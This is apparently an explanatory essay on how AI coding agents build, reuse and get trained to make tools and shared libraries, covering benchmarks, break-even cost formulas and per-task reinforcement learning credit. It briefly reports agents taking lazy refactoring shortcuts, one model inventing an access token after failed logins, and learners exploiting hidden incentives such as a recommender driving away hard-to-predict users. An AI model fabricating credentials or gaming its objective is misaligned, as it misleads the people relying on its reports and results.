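They also made a benchmark, MiniCode, in which a system has to turn a set of related programs into a shared library plus shorter programs. On ten sets of solutions to programming-competition problems, Librarian cut the description length by 47% and the number of tokens by 34%. The share of tests passed rose by about 6 points to 90.7%, presumably because Librarian used the tests to choose between candidates. The libraries averaged ten functions, each called about five times.

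Coding agents did worse when they had to design the library on their own. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, reduced the description length of the competition programs by 23%. On ten pairs of larger repositories written by another AI, it increased the length every time, by 22% to 115%, and some tests failed in four of the ten cases. Sometimes Claude Code wrote a library, imported it, and then rewrote the same functions instead of calling them. Other agents hardly edited the code. Kovačič and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible, because some agents earn rewards only for correctness and the original code already passes every test.

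The models above date from early 2025. *CodeTaste*, a benchmark based on refactorings that people made in real codebases, tests separately whether agents can carry out a refactoring and whether they can think of one. With detailed instructions, agents matched the human version by up to 69.6%. With only a vague area to focus on, the best agent working directly reached 7.9%. There can be several good ways to reorganise the same code, so a low score doesn't prove that the agent's refactoring was bad, but *CodeTaste* reports that agents often took lazy shortcuts.

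The later version of *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* also applies Librarian to ten files from Hugging Face's Transformers, a collection of AI model implementations that nearly 400,000 GitHub projects depend on. Librarian cut the files' description length to 67.2% of the original, and the code still passed all of the project's own tests. The best three refactorings averaged 18 shared functions and classes, with between four and five calls to each. Generating and testing each refactoring took about half an hour.

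Other recent systems focus more on what can go wrong when an agent merges code. *ToolLibGen* (2025) combines related small tools that were each written for a single question. When one language model did this in a single pass, it often lost details of the originals, so a second agent reviews each merged version and sends it back until it covers everything the old tools did. *Super Library Agent* (2026) maintains one library for several applications at once. One way of choosing what to share produced the largest library but also less accurate applications, because each piece of code the agent moved could introduce a bug. Removing repetition within each application first helped, because the agent that looked across applications tended to miss it.

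Agents can also edit shared code when they reuse it. *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) describes a system that breaks existing repositories into components and stores each one with its tests, settings and documentation. When a user asks for a new repository, the system picks the components it needs and edits them to fit, whereas code normally calls a library's components unchanged. Two projects that need nearly the same thing can therefore reuse the same component, but each then has its own version to maintain.

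### Why the agent that solves the tasks needs no foresight

With a separate refactoring phase, the agent that solves the tasks can consider only the current one. It never has to guess whether a login function will be useful later, because the refactoring process can count how many times login code has already appeared. That process minimises a sum over every program in the collection, so the fourteen tokens for storing a function in the earlier example count against the savings in all the programs that call it. Under per-task scoring, all fourteen would count against whichever task came first.

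An agent doesn't need foresight to use the library either. A call to a tested function is shorter and easier to get right than the code it replaces, so it can help with the current task, and ordinary training can reward using the library.

The foresight comes from the people who set up the process. They decide to spend half an hour or a year of computing on a refactoring because they expect code that was useful several times to be useful again. An agent could also be trained to refactor well. Kovačič and colleagues suggest creating sets of related repositories for this training and basing the reward on compression. SkillOS already has a compression term in its reward.

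A language model can't read thousands of programs together, so ReGAL works in batches, and Librarian refactored three programs at a time in the competition tests. If a pattern occurs only once in each of several batches, no batch contains the repetition that would justify storing it. Librarian reduces this problem by adding the functions it has already made to later prompts, but the first batch still has to contain enough repetition to produce the function.

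### When the shortest library isn't the most useful

A function can save space without being useful. "3 plus something times something" is the function that saves the most space in Stitch's three example programs, but it is hard to think of a future task that would need it. Minimising the number of tokens can also make code hard to read, as it notoriously does in code golf, a game where programmers compete to write the shortest possible program.

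Measuring description length by probability under a language model helps, because cryptic code is improbable and so counts as long. In a study for the later version of *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, 14 people made 129 comparisons between refactorings. They tended to prefer those with the lowest description length, then those with the fewest tokens, and then those with the best score on a traditional measure of maintainability. Only the difference between description length and the maintainability measure was statistically significant.

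However, this measure is less closely tied to reuse than token count is. A function with a single caller can't reduce the number of tokens, but it can lower the description length if it makes the code more natural. About 38% of the functions in Librarian's competition libraries were used only once. Kovačič and colleagues defend these functions by arguing that human programmers also split up code to make it clearer. That is a fair defence of the code's style, but these functions have shown no sign of saving work on other tasks, and the 2025 version lists as a limitation that compression may not track reuse.

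There is some direct evidence that choosing refactorings by description length helps on new tasks. Kovačič and colleagues had ReGAL generate five candidate refactorings and keep the one with the lowest description length. GPT-3.5's success rose from 49.3% to 69.9% on new drawing tasks and from 90.2% to 94.7% on new date questions. They didn't report results for picking one of the five at random, so some of the gain might come from having more candidates to test.

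Compression sometimes finds no reusable patterns. *REFACTOR-VLA* (2026) applied this kind of compression to 200 recorded robot tasks. It found three reusable patterns in the language describing the tasks, the most valuable being "pick up X, place in basket", but none in the robot's movements at any of the five thresholds tested. The movements may still have shared patterns that the method could not detect.

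A more basic problem is that the objective only counts past tasks. The process will store a pattern that appeared twice last month and never appears again, but leave out one that has appeared only once and that every future task will need. DreamCoder and Stitch guard against the first mistake by discarding functions that are useful in only one task, but this makes the second more likely. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) calls the usual approach retrospective and tests whether people instead choose functions that will also shorten the programs they expect to write later. To do the same, a refactoring process would have to predict future tasks, which refactoring afterwards was supposed to make unnecessary.

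How much this matters depends on how quickly the tasks change. Librarian built a library from five of the Transformers models and used it to refactor five others, whose description length fell to 73% of the original. But these models belong to one project and share many parts. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried a harder case, where the agent had to craft kinds of Minecraft objects that never appeared while ReGAL was building the library. The agent solved 7.8% of the tasks without the library and 11.4% with it. Deleting the functions that did badly on 20 examples of the new kind raised this to 14.9%, and rerunning the whole refactoring process on those examples raised it to 17.2%.

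## How many times must a tool be reused to repay its cost?

Moving a 12-token pattern into a library shortened the code from the pattern's second use onward, but that calculation left out the work of making the tool. An agent spends tokens, money and time writing and testing a function, then a little more on every later task to keep it available.

### The break-even rule

Let $K$ be the extra cost of writing and testing a tool compared with writing a throwaway script. Let $s$ be the saving each time the agent uses the tool, and $p$ the chance that a task needs it. Let $m$ be the cost per task of storing, retrieving and reading the tool, which applies even to tasks that don't need it. Let $H$ be the number of remaining tasks that count toward the payoff.

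Over those $H$ tasks, the agent can expect to use the tool $pH$ times and save $pHs$. It pays $K$ once and $m$ on every task, so it should build the tool when

$$pHs > K + mH$$

If $ps$ is greater than $m$, this is the same as

$$H > \frac{K}{ps - m}$$

If $ps \le m$, the tool never breaks even, however many tasks follow. Otherwise, it breaks even after $K/(s - m/p)$ reuses, because each use has to offset the running cost of the $1/p$ tasks that pass, on average, between uses.

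As a made-up example, suppose writing a login function takes an extra 2,000 tokens, each use saves 500, and the function's description adds 20 tokens to every task. If one task in ten needs a login, the function saves an average of 50 tokens per task, or 30 after subtracting the description. The agent recovers the 2,000 tokens after 67 tasks, or about seven uses. If the description added no tokens, this would take 40 tasks, or four uses. If only one task in 25 needed a login, the average saving would equal the 20 tokens the description adds, and the agent would never recover the 2,000.

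Later savings may also count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ applied once per task, the condition becomes

$$(ps - m)(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^H) > K$$

The sum in brackets can never exceed $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 9 for $\gamma = 0.9$. In the login example, a discount factor of 0.99 delays break-even from 67 tasks to 112. With a factor of 0.98, the function's total discounted savings can never exceed 1,470 tokens, so it isn't worth writing.

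All these quantities need the same unit. If a tool makes success more likely, $s$ should include the value of the extra successes. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the choice similarly, as whether the savings from reuse justify the costs of building, accessing and managing the tool. The agent can measure $K$ once it has written the tool, but it has to forecast $p$ and $H$.

### LATM: an expensive maker and a cheap user

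*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes LATM, a system in which an expensive model makes a tool once for each kind of problem and a cheap model uses it from then on. In the main experiments, GPT-4 made the tools and GPT-3.5 Turbo used them.

One kind of problem gives clues about five objects and asks for their order. GPT-4 makes the tool in three stages:

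1. **Proposing.** GPT-4 sees three solved examples and writes a Python function meant to solve any problem of that kind. Here, the function tries every possible order and picks the one that fits the clues. If the code crashes, GPT-4 sees the error and tries again.
2. **Verifying.** GPT-4 gets three new examples, turns each question into a call to the function, and runs the calls to check the answers. If a test fails, it can correct the call but not the function.
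3. **Wrapping.** The system packages the function with the worked examples from the verifying stage, which show how to turn a question into a call.

GPT-3.5 Turbo then reads this package and a new question, and writes a single function call, which Python then runs. During verification, GPT-4 used an error message to correct a mistake only twice in 60 trials. The main benefit of verification was to supply the examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo copies.

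The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 240 new questions per task. Without a tool, the models reasoned step by step on the first four tasks and answered directly on the last two.

| Task | GPT-3.5, no tool | GPT-3.5 with tool | GPT-4, no tool | GPT-4 with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 | 86.6 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
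| Closing brackets | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 | 87.5 |
| Sorting words | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 99.1 |
| Finding a number from its remainders | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 | 100.0 |

With the tool, the cheaper model beat unaided GPT-4 on four tasks and came within half a point of it on another. On ordering objects, it scored nine points lower than GPT-4, so the lower price there came with more wrong answers.

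If a GPT-4 call costs $C$ and a GPT-3.5 Turbo call costs $c$, answering $n$ questions with GPT-4 costs $O(nC)$, while LATM costs $O(nc + C)$. At the time, $C$ was over 15 times $c$. The $O$ notation leaves out constant factors, including the number of GPT-4 calls needed to make the tool.

If $C = 15$, $c = 1$ and making the tool takes ten expensive calls, then $K$ is 150 and each use saves 14. After ten uses, LATM would have cost 160 and GPT-4 alone 150. The tool repays its cost on the 11th use, when the totals are 161 and 165. Over 240 questions, LATM would cost 390 instead of 3,600.

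Failed attempts raise the number of uses needed to break even. GPT-4 produced a working tool in only three of five attempts each for ordering objects and for scheduling. If every attempt took ten calls and 60% succeeded, the expected cost of a working tool would be 250, and the tool would repay it at the 18th use. GPT-3.5 Turbo costs less as a tool maker, but it failed all five attempts on three of the six tasks, mostly because its functions worked only on the examples it had seen.

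The saving comes from switching from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the tool makes accurate enough to use. GPT-4 with a tool still costs $O(nC)$, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is just as cheap without one.

In the table's experiments, the models are told which kind of problem they have. For a mixed stream of requests, Cai and colleagues add a dispatcher, another cheap model that checks whether an existing tool fits. If one does, the dispatcher passes the request and the tool to the tool user. Otherwise, a powerful model or a person solves the problem, and the system saves the request until it has enough similar ones to make a new tool. On mixed sets of 100 questions, the dispatcher picked the right tool 95% of the time. When some questions came from unfamiliar tasks, it correctly decided whether to ask for a new tool 96% of the time. Real requests are often harder to tell apart than these six kinds of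 problem. The dispatcher also adds a cheap call to every request, which in the illustration would move break-even to the 12th use, even if every request needed the tool.

As with Voyager, LATM's designers built the foresight into the pipeline. They decided when to make a tool and prompted the model to write general functions. Waiting for several similar requests is a crude way to estimate $p$, since a problem that has come up several times will probably come up again.

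### Measured costs of making a skill

In *MUSE-Autoskill*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the tokens used to make a skill and the tokens saved by reusing it for three agents, all using GPT-5.5. Each agent solved a task, turned its solution into a skill, then repeated the task with the skill. The table gives median tokens, in thousands. The last column applies the break-even rule to those medians, with the agent without a skill as the baseline.

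| Agent | Making the skill | Per run, no skill | Per run, own skill | Uses to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-Autoskill | 364 | 579 | 499 | 5 |
| Claude Code | 557 | 503 | 352 | 4 |
| Codex | 446 | 325 | 922 | never |

Lin and colleagues report that MUSE-Autoskill's skills break even after about three uses. The number is that low because they compare these skills with human-written ones, which use more tokens than having no skill. It suits someone who already has human-written skills, but five is the better number for someone who has none.

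Codex's skills nearly tripled its token use but cut the median time from 944 seconds to 423. Making a skill took 229 seconds, so its first use saved more time than it took to make. The skill's value therefore depends on whether the user is short of time or tokens.

All these numbers make the skills look better than they are. The agents reused each skill on the task it came from, so $p$ was 1 and the skill always fitted. The numbers also cover only the 44 to 47 tasks out of 75 for which an agent produced a usable skill.

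More careful ways of making skills cost much more. *SkillGen* (2026) collects many attempts, then drafts, refines and verifies a skill, at an average of 5.6 million tokens, or about $8.20. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes an agent filing a change request in a business system. A saved skill gave the agent the field values the system accepts, which prevented two failed lookups and a failed command and cut the cost from $0.51 to $0.34. At that saving of $0.17 per use, an $8.20 skill would need 49 uses to repay its cost. This is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different systems.

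The saving can be much larger when tasks repeat the same steps. Reuse cut token use by up to 80% on *SkillCraft* (2026), a benchmark of 126 tasks built around recurring sequences of tool calls.

### The running cost of a library

The running cost $m$ may be small for one skill, but it adds up if an agent reads the index of a whole library at every step. Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) tested their company's system for making skills in *Learning by Doing*. As in LATM, a strong model, here Claude Opus 5.5, solves tasks first so that cheaper models can follow its procedures. On AppWorld, the index of all 62 skills added about 2,300 tokens to every model call, so an agent that makes 15 calls reads about 35,000 extra tokens.

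Success rates rose in all nine AppWorld comparisons, but the tokens used per success also rose in seven of them. The two exceptions were the comparisons with the longest attempts. On banking tasks, which can take millions of tokens, skills reduced the tokens per success in all eight comparisons, by 7.0% to 44.6%. Chalef and colleagues say this is because long tasks spread the index's tokens over more work, though they didn't test the index separately. They also point out that an agent that searches for skills wouldn't have to carry the full index.

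A skill takes tokens and time to read, and it can also give the agent more to do. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines 182 cases where an agent succeeded with a skill but used more tokens and time than in a comparison run, and at least one of the two more than doubled. The main cause in 62.6% of cases was extra procedure, most often repeated testing that the task didn't need. In another 25.3%, it was the length of the skill and its reference files. Dong and colleagues selected these cases for their high token or time use, so the percentages don't measure how often skills waste effort.

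A skill seems to add few tokens to a typical task. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports a median of 1.09 times the tokens of a run without the skill, but a mean of 1.91 times. In one task, a skill multiplied token use by 22 and raised the pass rate by 14 points. A few such tasks can use up the tokens saved on many others.

In software work, skills often improve results without saving tokens. *Learning Globally Reusable Skills for Coding Agents* (2026) reports 489,000 tokens per case for the basic agent, 593,000 with its own skills and 621,000 with human-written ones. The agents in *Hierarchical Skill Evolution for Coding Agent* (2026) also solved more problems with skills, but processed more text in all four settings. Reusing these skills would never save tokens overall, so the extra problems solved have to justify making them.

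### Rewriting skills to make them cheaper

Shortening a skill can increase its running cost. In *What Should a Skill Remember?*, Xing, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewrote skills to keep mainly the order of steps and checks. The text became 42% shorter, but the agent used 14% more tokens while working. A shorter skill can leave out a detail, such as an exact command, which the agent then has to rediscover.

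Cost-aware skill rewriting chooses which parts of a skill to keep for each task. One kind of rewrite keeps code and commands, another keeps rules and formulas, and a third keeps the workflow. A simple statistical model uses features of the skill, such as its length and how much code it contains, to predict which rewrite will best balance quality and cost. The model is trained on a score that rewards quality and lower total cost, and penalises any increase in the tokens the agent uses while working.

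On 20 held-out tasks, the chosen rewrites cut total tokens by 7.0% with no loss of quality. Always keeping rules and formulas saved 8%, but quality fell by about a third. On three other combinations of agent and model, the chosen rewrites saved 14.7% on average, although those tests included tasks that Xing and colleagues had used to develop the method.

Saving tokens may not save money. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, calculated the bill for 40 tasks. Providers charge less for text that repeats from one call to the next, and 95% of the input tokens qualified for this lower rate. With a small model, skills up to 54% shorter cost $0.0066 to $0.0075 per task, compared with $0.0062 for the originals. When a language model did the rewriting, the success rate also fell, from 42.5% to between 29.2% and 37.5%, although with 40 tasks these drops could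 be due to chance. Preparing the rewrites cost $5.40, and the small model produced no savings to offset it.

The two papers don't flatly contradict each other. Xing and colleagues counted tokens and matched the rewrite to the task, while Xu and Wu counted dollars and applied each kind of rewrite to every task. A 7% saving in tokens could easily save almost no money if most of those tokens were cheap.

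### How the episode boundary changes the decision

So far, $H$ has been the number of later tasks that matter to the user. In training, it is the number of later tasks in the same episode. Suppose the agent can also use the tool $u$ more times within the present task. It should then build the tool when

$$us + H(ps - m) > K$$

With one task per episode, $H$ is 0 and the condition becomes $us > K$. Savings on later tasks no longer count, however large they are, so only reuse within the current task can justify $K$.

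In the login example, the function would save a net 28,000 tokens for a user with 1,000 tasks to come. If training penalized token use and scored each task alone, it would count only the 2,000 tokens needed to make the function. Putting two tasks in each episode raises $H$ to 1, but the function would then have to save more than 2,000 tokens on the second task, and it saves 500. Slightly longer episodes therefore reward making a tool only if it saves more tokens than it took to make within a few tasks, unless training adds a bonus for reuse.

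### Tools made and reused within one task

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to reuse a tool before the episode ends. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a code search tool takes 3,000 tokens to write and saves 300 per search, and that one step in ten is a search. The tool breaks even at 100 steps. It would lose 1,500 tokens on a 50-step task and gain 4,500 on a 250-step one. Longer tasks also require less foresight, because after the fifth awkward search the agent can see that more are likely.

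The savings can also grow faster than the length of the task, because the agent rereads its earlier output at every call. In *Hierarchical Skill Evolution for Coding Agent*, an agent without skills read about 312,000 words over 52 steps on one benchmark and 2.4 million over 142 steps on another. A tool that prints 20 relevant lines instead of 500 therefore saves tokens on every later call.

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested tool making within a single software issue, such as a bug report. The agent starts with only the command line and has up to 250 steps. Its prompt explains how to write tools as Python scripts, and after each step a message reminds it to consider whether a new tool would help. In one run, it wrote an editing tool that warns when it can't find the text it should replace. The standard `sed` command changes nothing in that case and still reports success.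 In another run, it wrote a program to display library catalogue records, which it needed for that issue.

All four models tested solved more of the 500 issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark when they made tools. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's solve rate rose from 70.6% to 75.4%, and its average cost per issue rose from $0.56 to $0.68. GPT-5's solve rate rose from 65.0% to 68.4%, while its average cost per issue fell from $0.28 to $0.27. The cost per solved issue therefore rose by about 14% with Claude and fell by about 8% with GPT-5. With Claude, the tools were worth making only if the extra solved issues justified the higher cost.

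A smaller test on 50 issues suggests that the timing of tool making matters. Claude solved 62% without tool making, 64% when only the opening prompt mentioned it, and 76% with the reminder after every step. Yet the reminder raised the average number of tools only from 2.9 to 3.3. Tool making hurt the weakest model, GPT-5-Nano, which often got stuck in a loop and fell from 44% to 14%.

Agents also write many scripts that they never reuse. In *CUAWright* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol created 776 executable files while doing computer tasks, and only 24.7% of them appeared in more than one command. Some of the others may still have been worthwhile, because a tool used once is worth making if that use saves more than $K$. One agent looking for medical records among a user's files wrote a script to combine all the images into one, so it could read them together instead of opening each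 in turn.

A tool written by Live-SWE-agent must save more effort than it took to write within a single issue, because the agent starts afresh on the next one. Its prompt, reproduced in *Learning from Repair Experience* (2026), asks for at least a simple editing tool and adds that a tool "does not need to be general". The agent therefore writes another editing tool for each new issue. Xia and colleagues suggest saving the useful tools for later tasks.

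Saving tools may not help much if a strong model can easily write them again. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compares office-work agents that could keep their own tools with agents that had only the command line. Average scores showed no detectable gain on tasks in which agents used their own tools. With Opus 4.8, reused tools succeeded about as often as freshly written commands, and with GPT-5.5 they succeeded less often. Better models make tools easier to write, but they also reduce $s$, because the agent can manage well without the tools.

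## What does an agent learn about tool making when each task is scored alone?

Training makes an agent more or less likely to write a tool, depending on which rewards are included. The agent never works out whether the tool will save as much effort as it takes to write.

### Why the expected gradient is zero

GRPO and most other methods for training agents build on the policy gradient, which is the direction to move the model's weights $\theta$ in order to raise the expected return $J$:

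$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,(G_t - b)\Big]$$

Here $a_t$ is a token the agent writes, $s_t$ is everything it has read and written so far, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability it gives that token. $G_t$ is the return from that point on, and $b$ is a baseline such as the group's average reward. The training update for each token is scaled by $G_t - b$. Under per-task scoring, $G_t$ contains only the current task's reward.

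Suppose the agent has finished a task and now writes a function to save for later. Nothing it writes can change the task's reward any more, so $G_t - b$ is the same whichever token it picks. The expected push is that fixed number times

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Probabilities add up to 1, so making one token more likely makes others less likely, and these changes cancel on average. The expected gradient is therefore zero, however useful the function is.

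The agent can also write the function partway through the task. Let $q$ be the probability that it does so, and let $R_{\text{tool}}$ and $R_{\text{direct}}$ be the expected rewards with and without the function. The overall expected reward is $J = qR_{\text{tool}} + (1-q)R_{\text{direct}}$. Raising $q$ changes $J$ at the rate $R_{\text{tool}} - R_{\text{direct}}$, which is zero if the function makes no difference to the current task. If the function uses up turns or introduces a bug, the rate is negative and the agent learns to stop writing functions.

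A zero average doesn't freeze the habit. In the earlier Spotify example, training reinforced the reusable login function because that attempt happened to succeed, and would have discouraged it after a failure. These accidents cancel only over many groups, so the habit can drift. The same weights also produce everything else the agent writes, so training on other behaviour can shift it too. (Standard GRPO divides each attempt's update by its length, which makes the zero approximate.)

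Even systems that credit an edit to the skill library for its effect on later tasks can't do this for the last edit in an episode, because no task follows to test it. In *EASE* (2026), that edit gets no direct training signal. *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model to maintain the library and gives all its edits in a sequence of tasks the same advantage. The last edit therefore shares the credit for tasks that were already over, which on average teaches the model nothing about that edit. The model can learn about it only from other parts of the reward, such as a judge's rating of the skills.

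A reward that depends only weakly on a skill's quality can also discourage work on skills. Shen, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to edit a skill file or leave it unchanged. Their method rewards an edit if an agent does better on a test query with the new version than with the old one. In one variant, they based the reward only on the agent's score with the new version. A good score could then come from an easy query or a capable agent, and the model mostly chose to leave the file alone. On a set of customer-service tasks, this variant's skills led to a 46.7% success rate, compared with 44.2% before reinforcement learning and 55.8% with the full method. Even this weaker reward came from using the edited skill, so it contained some information about the edit, while a reward fixed before the agent writes the skill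 contains none.

### A two-task example

Suppose an agent faces two related tasks. It can solve each one directly, or write a tool during the first and use it in the second. The chances of success below are made up.

| | First task | Second task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve both directly | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Write a tool first | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.70 |

If training scores each task alone, writing the tool lowers the first task's reward by 0.05, so the agent learns not to write it. The 95% on the second task doesn't count toward that reward. Under GRPO, if every attempt at the second task starts with the tool, they all share the benefit, and subtracting the group's average reward removes it.

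Asking an untrained agent to write reusable functions could plausibly lower its success rate by about five points. The model that Wang and colleagues started from solved 39.2% of AppWorld tasks with an ordinary prompt, according to earlier work they cite. It solved 34.7% when their prompt asked it to write reusable functions but the library stayed empty. The gap could be partly chance, since both figures varied by three points or more. In one failed attempt with this prompt, the model kept rewriting its phone login function, got invalid credentials, and finally made up an access token.

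Training would discourage tool making slowly, though. Individual attempts vary by chance, so a five-point difference in success would take about 550 attempts of each kind to reach two standard errors. A habit that lowers success only slightly could persist through a short training run.

If both tasks belong to one episode and the tool-writing tokens get credit for both, the tool wins by 1.70 to 1.60. With a discount factor $g$ on the second task, it wins when

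$$0.75 + 0.95g > 0.80 + 0.80g$$

which simplifies to $0.15g > 0.05$, or $g > 1/3$. This is the break-even rule again, with a cost of 0.05 and a saving of 0.15 on one later task. If the tool helped equally on two later tasks, the threshold would fall to about 0.26, and with an endless series it would approach 0.25.

The threshold exists only because writing the tool lowers the reward on the first task. If it didn't, any discount factor above zero would favour a useful tool. *SkillRise* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is roughly such a case. Its agent revises a skill document in a separate step after each task, and training credits the revision only with discounted rewards from later tasks. Discount factors of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 gave final results within about one percentage point of one another. The researchers didn't try zero, at which the revision would have earned no reward.

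### Why agents make tools anyway

The zero-gradient argument applies only to tools that don't help with the current task. It also covers only what the agent learns from training, and the agent may already have a habit of writing tools before training starts.

Training can reward tool making within a single task if the task is to write a tool. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes SMITH, which trains a small model partly on "build" tasks. The model sees a description and a few examples, then writes a function. Its reward depends on how well the function answers questions the model hasn't seen, a judge's rating of the code, and a format check. The model earns the reward for correct answers only if they come from a successful tool call, so it can't skip the tool and reason in text. Scoring each task alone is enough here because the tool's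 later uses happen before the score is given, though the developers had to decide which uses to include.

Agents can also write tools by imitation. Language models learn from large amounts of human code, much of it written by people who expected to reuse it, so a prompt can get them to write tools without any reward. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the untrained model built a larger library than the fully trained agent did, but it used fewer of its functions and succeeded less often on the tasks where it used them. If following such a prompt lowers the score, per-task training will push the agent to follow it less.

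Demonstrations can teach better habits and carry information about later tasks. Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues trained their model on 1,129 examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet working through sets of three related tasks. They kept a set only if at least its first two tasks succeeded, because a failure on the second often meant that the skills from the first were faulty. The model therefore learned, without any reward, to imitate functions that had already passed a test of reuse.

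Learning from demonstrations still affected the model after reinforcement learning that scored each task alone. Wang and colleagues trained this model with ordinary GRPO, giving it an empty library for every task. It generated 1,284 tokens per task, compared with 3,613 for a model trained with GRPO but without demonstrations. Its success rate was slightly lower, at 66.1% rather than 69.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the patterns it first learned continued to constrain it. The evidence that it kept its concise style is clearer than the evidence that it kept making tools, because they don't report how many functions it wrote, and the prompt kept asking for functions.

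Cross-task credit also depends on what the agent already does, because reinforcement learning can strengthen the habit of writing good tools only if the agent sometimes writes them. With the full reward, Wang and colleagues' method reached 72.0% when it started from a model trained on demonstrations, but only 40.7% when it started from the untrained model.

An agent can also learn to revise its skills for later tasks and keep doing so in sequences longer than those it trained on. Lu and colleagues trained their agent on sequences of three tasks, in which it never revised its skill document after the third, and tested it on sequences of up to six. Success in ALFWorld, a simulated household, rose from 83.6% with sequences of two to 87.5% with sequences of six, so the agent could apparently keep making useful revisions after the third task, even though training had never rewarded any that late.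 However, the prompt still asked for a document that would help with later tasks, so the agent may have learned to follow that request well without learning a general tendency to prepare for future tasks.

### How an outer loop can reveal a hidden incentive

Training often has an inner loop that updates the weights and an outer loop that compares whole training runs and keeps the better ones. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that an outer loop can produce far-sighted behaviour even when the inner loop uses only immediate rewards.

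Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's later inputs caused by its own behaviour. A news recommender, for example, can raise its accuracy by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The shift can also be useful, as when an agent saves a tool and has it available at the start of the next task.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. When each task is scored alone but the library persists across tasks, the incentive to make tools is present, and the zero-gradient argument implies that it should stay hidden.

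Their main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always loses the agent half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round, much like writing a tool. It is worthwhile at any discount factor above ½. The inner loop used a discount factor of zero, so the agent should learn to defect. With an ordinary policy gradient and no outer loop, it almost always did.

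Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes the copies' learning rates. With large populations and short intervals, many learners came to cooperate, even though the rewards and the inner loop's discount factor had not changed. The same thing happened in a prediction test, where a worse prediction now would make the next target easier to predict.

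One explanation is that the outer loop has a longer horizon. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer policy gradient. Cooperation appeared only when that gradient summed rewards over more than one step.

That can't be the whole explanation, because population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. The other explanation is that a learner's moves are correlated from round to round. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current reward tends to be higher. The algorithm then credits the current move with a benefit that came from the previous one.

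Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, to show that correlation could be enough. They used a discount factor of zero and no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, and in some longer runs it continued to do so for 50,000 steps. This happened only when the agent started with a made-up memory of mutual defection and a first round in which the previous move was "cooperate". Without these starting conditions, it always learned to defect.

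They also simulated a news recommender. Population-based training made it accurate sooner, but its users' interests drifted further and the mix of users changed faster. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change only once accuracy passed 60%, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the incentive.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so another learner benefits from its investment. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the normal level, although small populations of learners compared after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work for the recommender, where the copies had become different from each other and needed different behaviour.

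### When a library lasts through training

Krueger and colleagues didn't test language models, and the policy in their prisoner's dilemma had a single parameter. Still, a library that persists during training similarly lets work on one task affect later tasks, and an outer loop can select for that effect.

*Skill1* (2026) keeps one library throughout training. After each task the agent writes a new skill. The reward for writing it is the task's reward minus the highest estimated usefulness of the skills the agent had retrieved. Both numbers are fixed before the agent writes, so this reward is the same whether it writes up the attempt well or badly. If the task succeeded, the system adds the skill to the library, where it can affect rewards for the rest of training.

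If developers train several agents this way, each with its own library, and keep the one that does best at the end, they select partly for agents that built good libraries, even if no single update rewarded building them. Choosing between saved versions of one agent can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues saved a version every five training steps and kept the one with the highest combined score on a development set. Part of that score was the share of scenarios in which the agent solved all three related tasks. A single choice like this selects much more weakly than population-based training, which copies the winners repeatedly.

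Scoring each task alone could also reinforce tool making through correlation. If each attempt at a second task inherits the library from its own first task, attempts that inherit good tools will succeed more often. Training then reinforces everything the agent wrote in those attempts, including any new tools. An agent that wrote tools in the first task will probably write more in the second, so tool making can get credit for a benefit that came from earlier tools. This might partly explain why Wang and colleagues' agents still built and used libraries, though smaller ones, in a variant that scored each task separately. The earlier demonstrations could also explain it.

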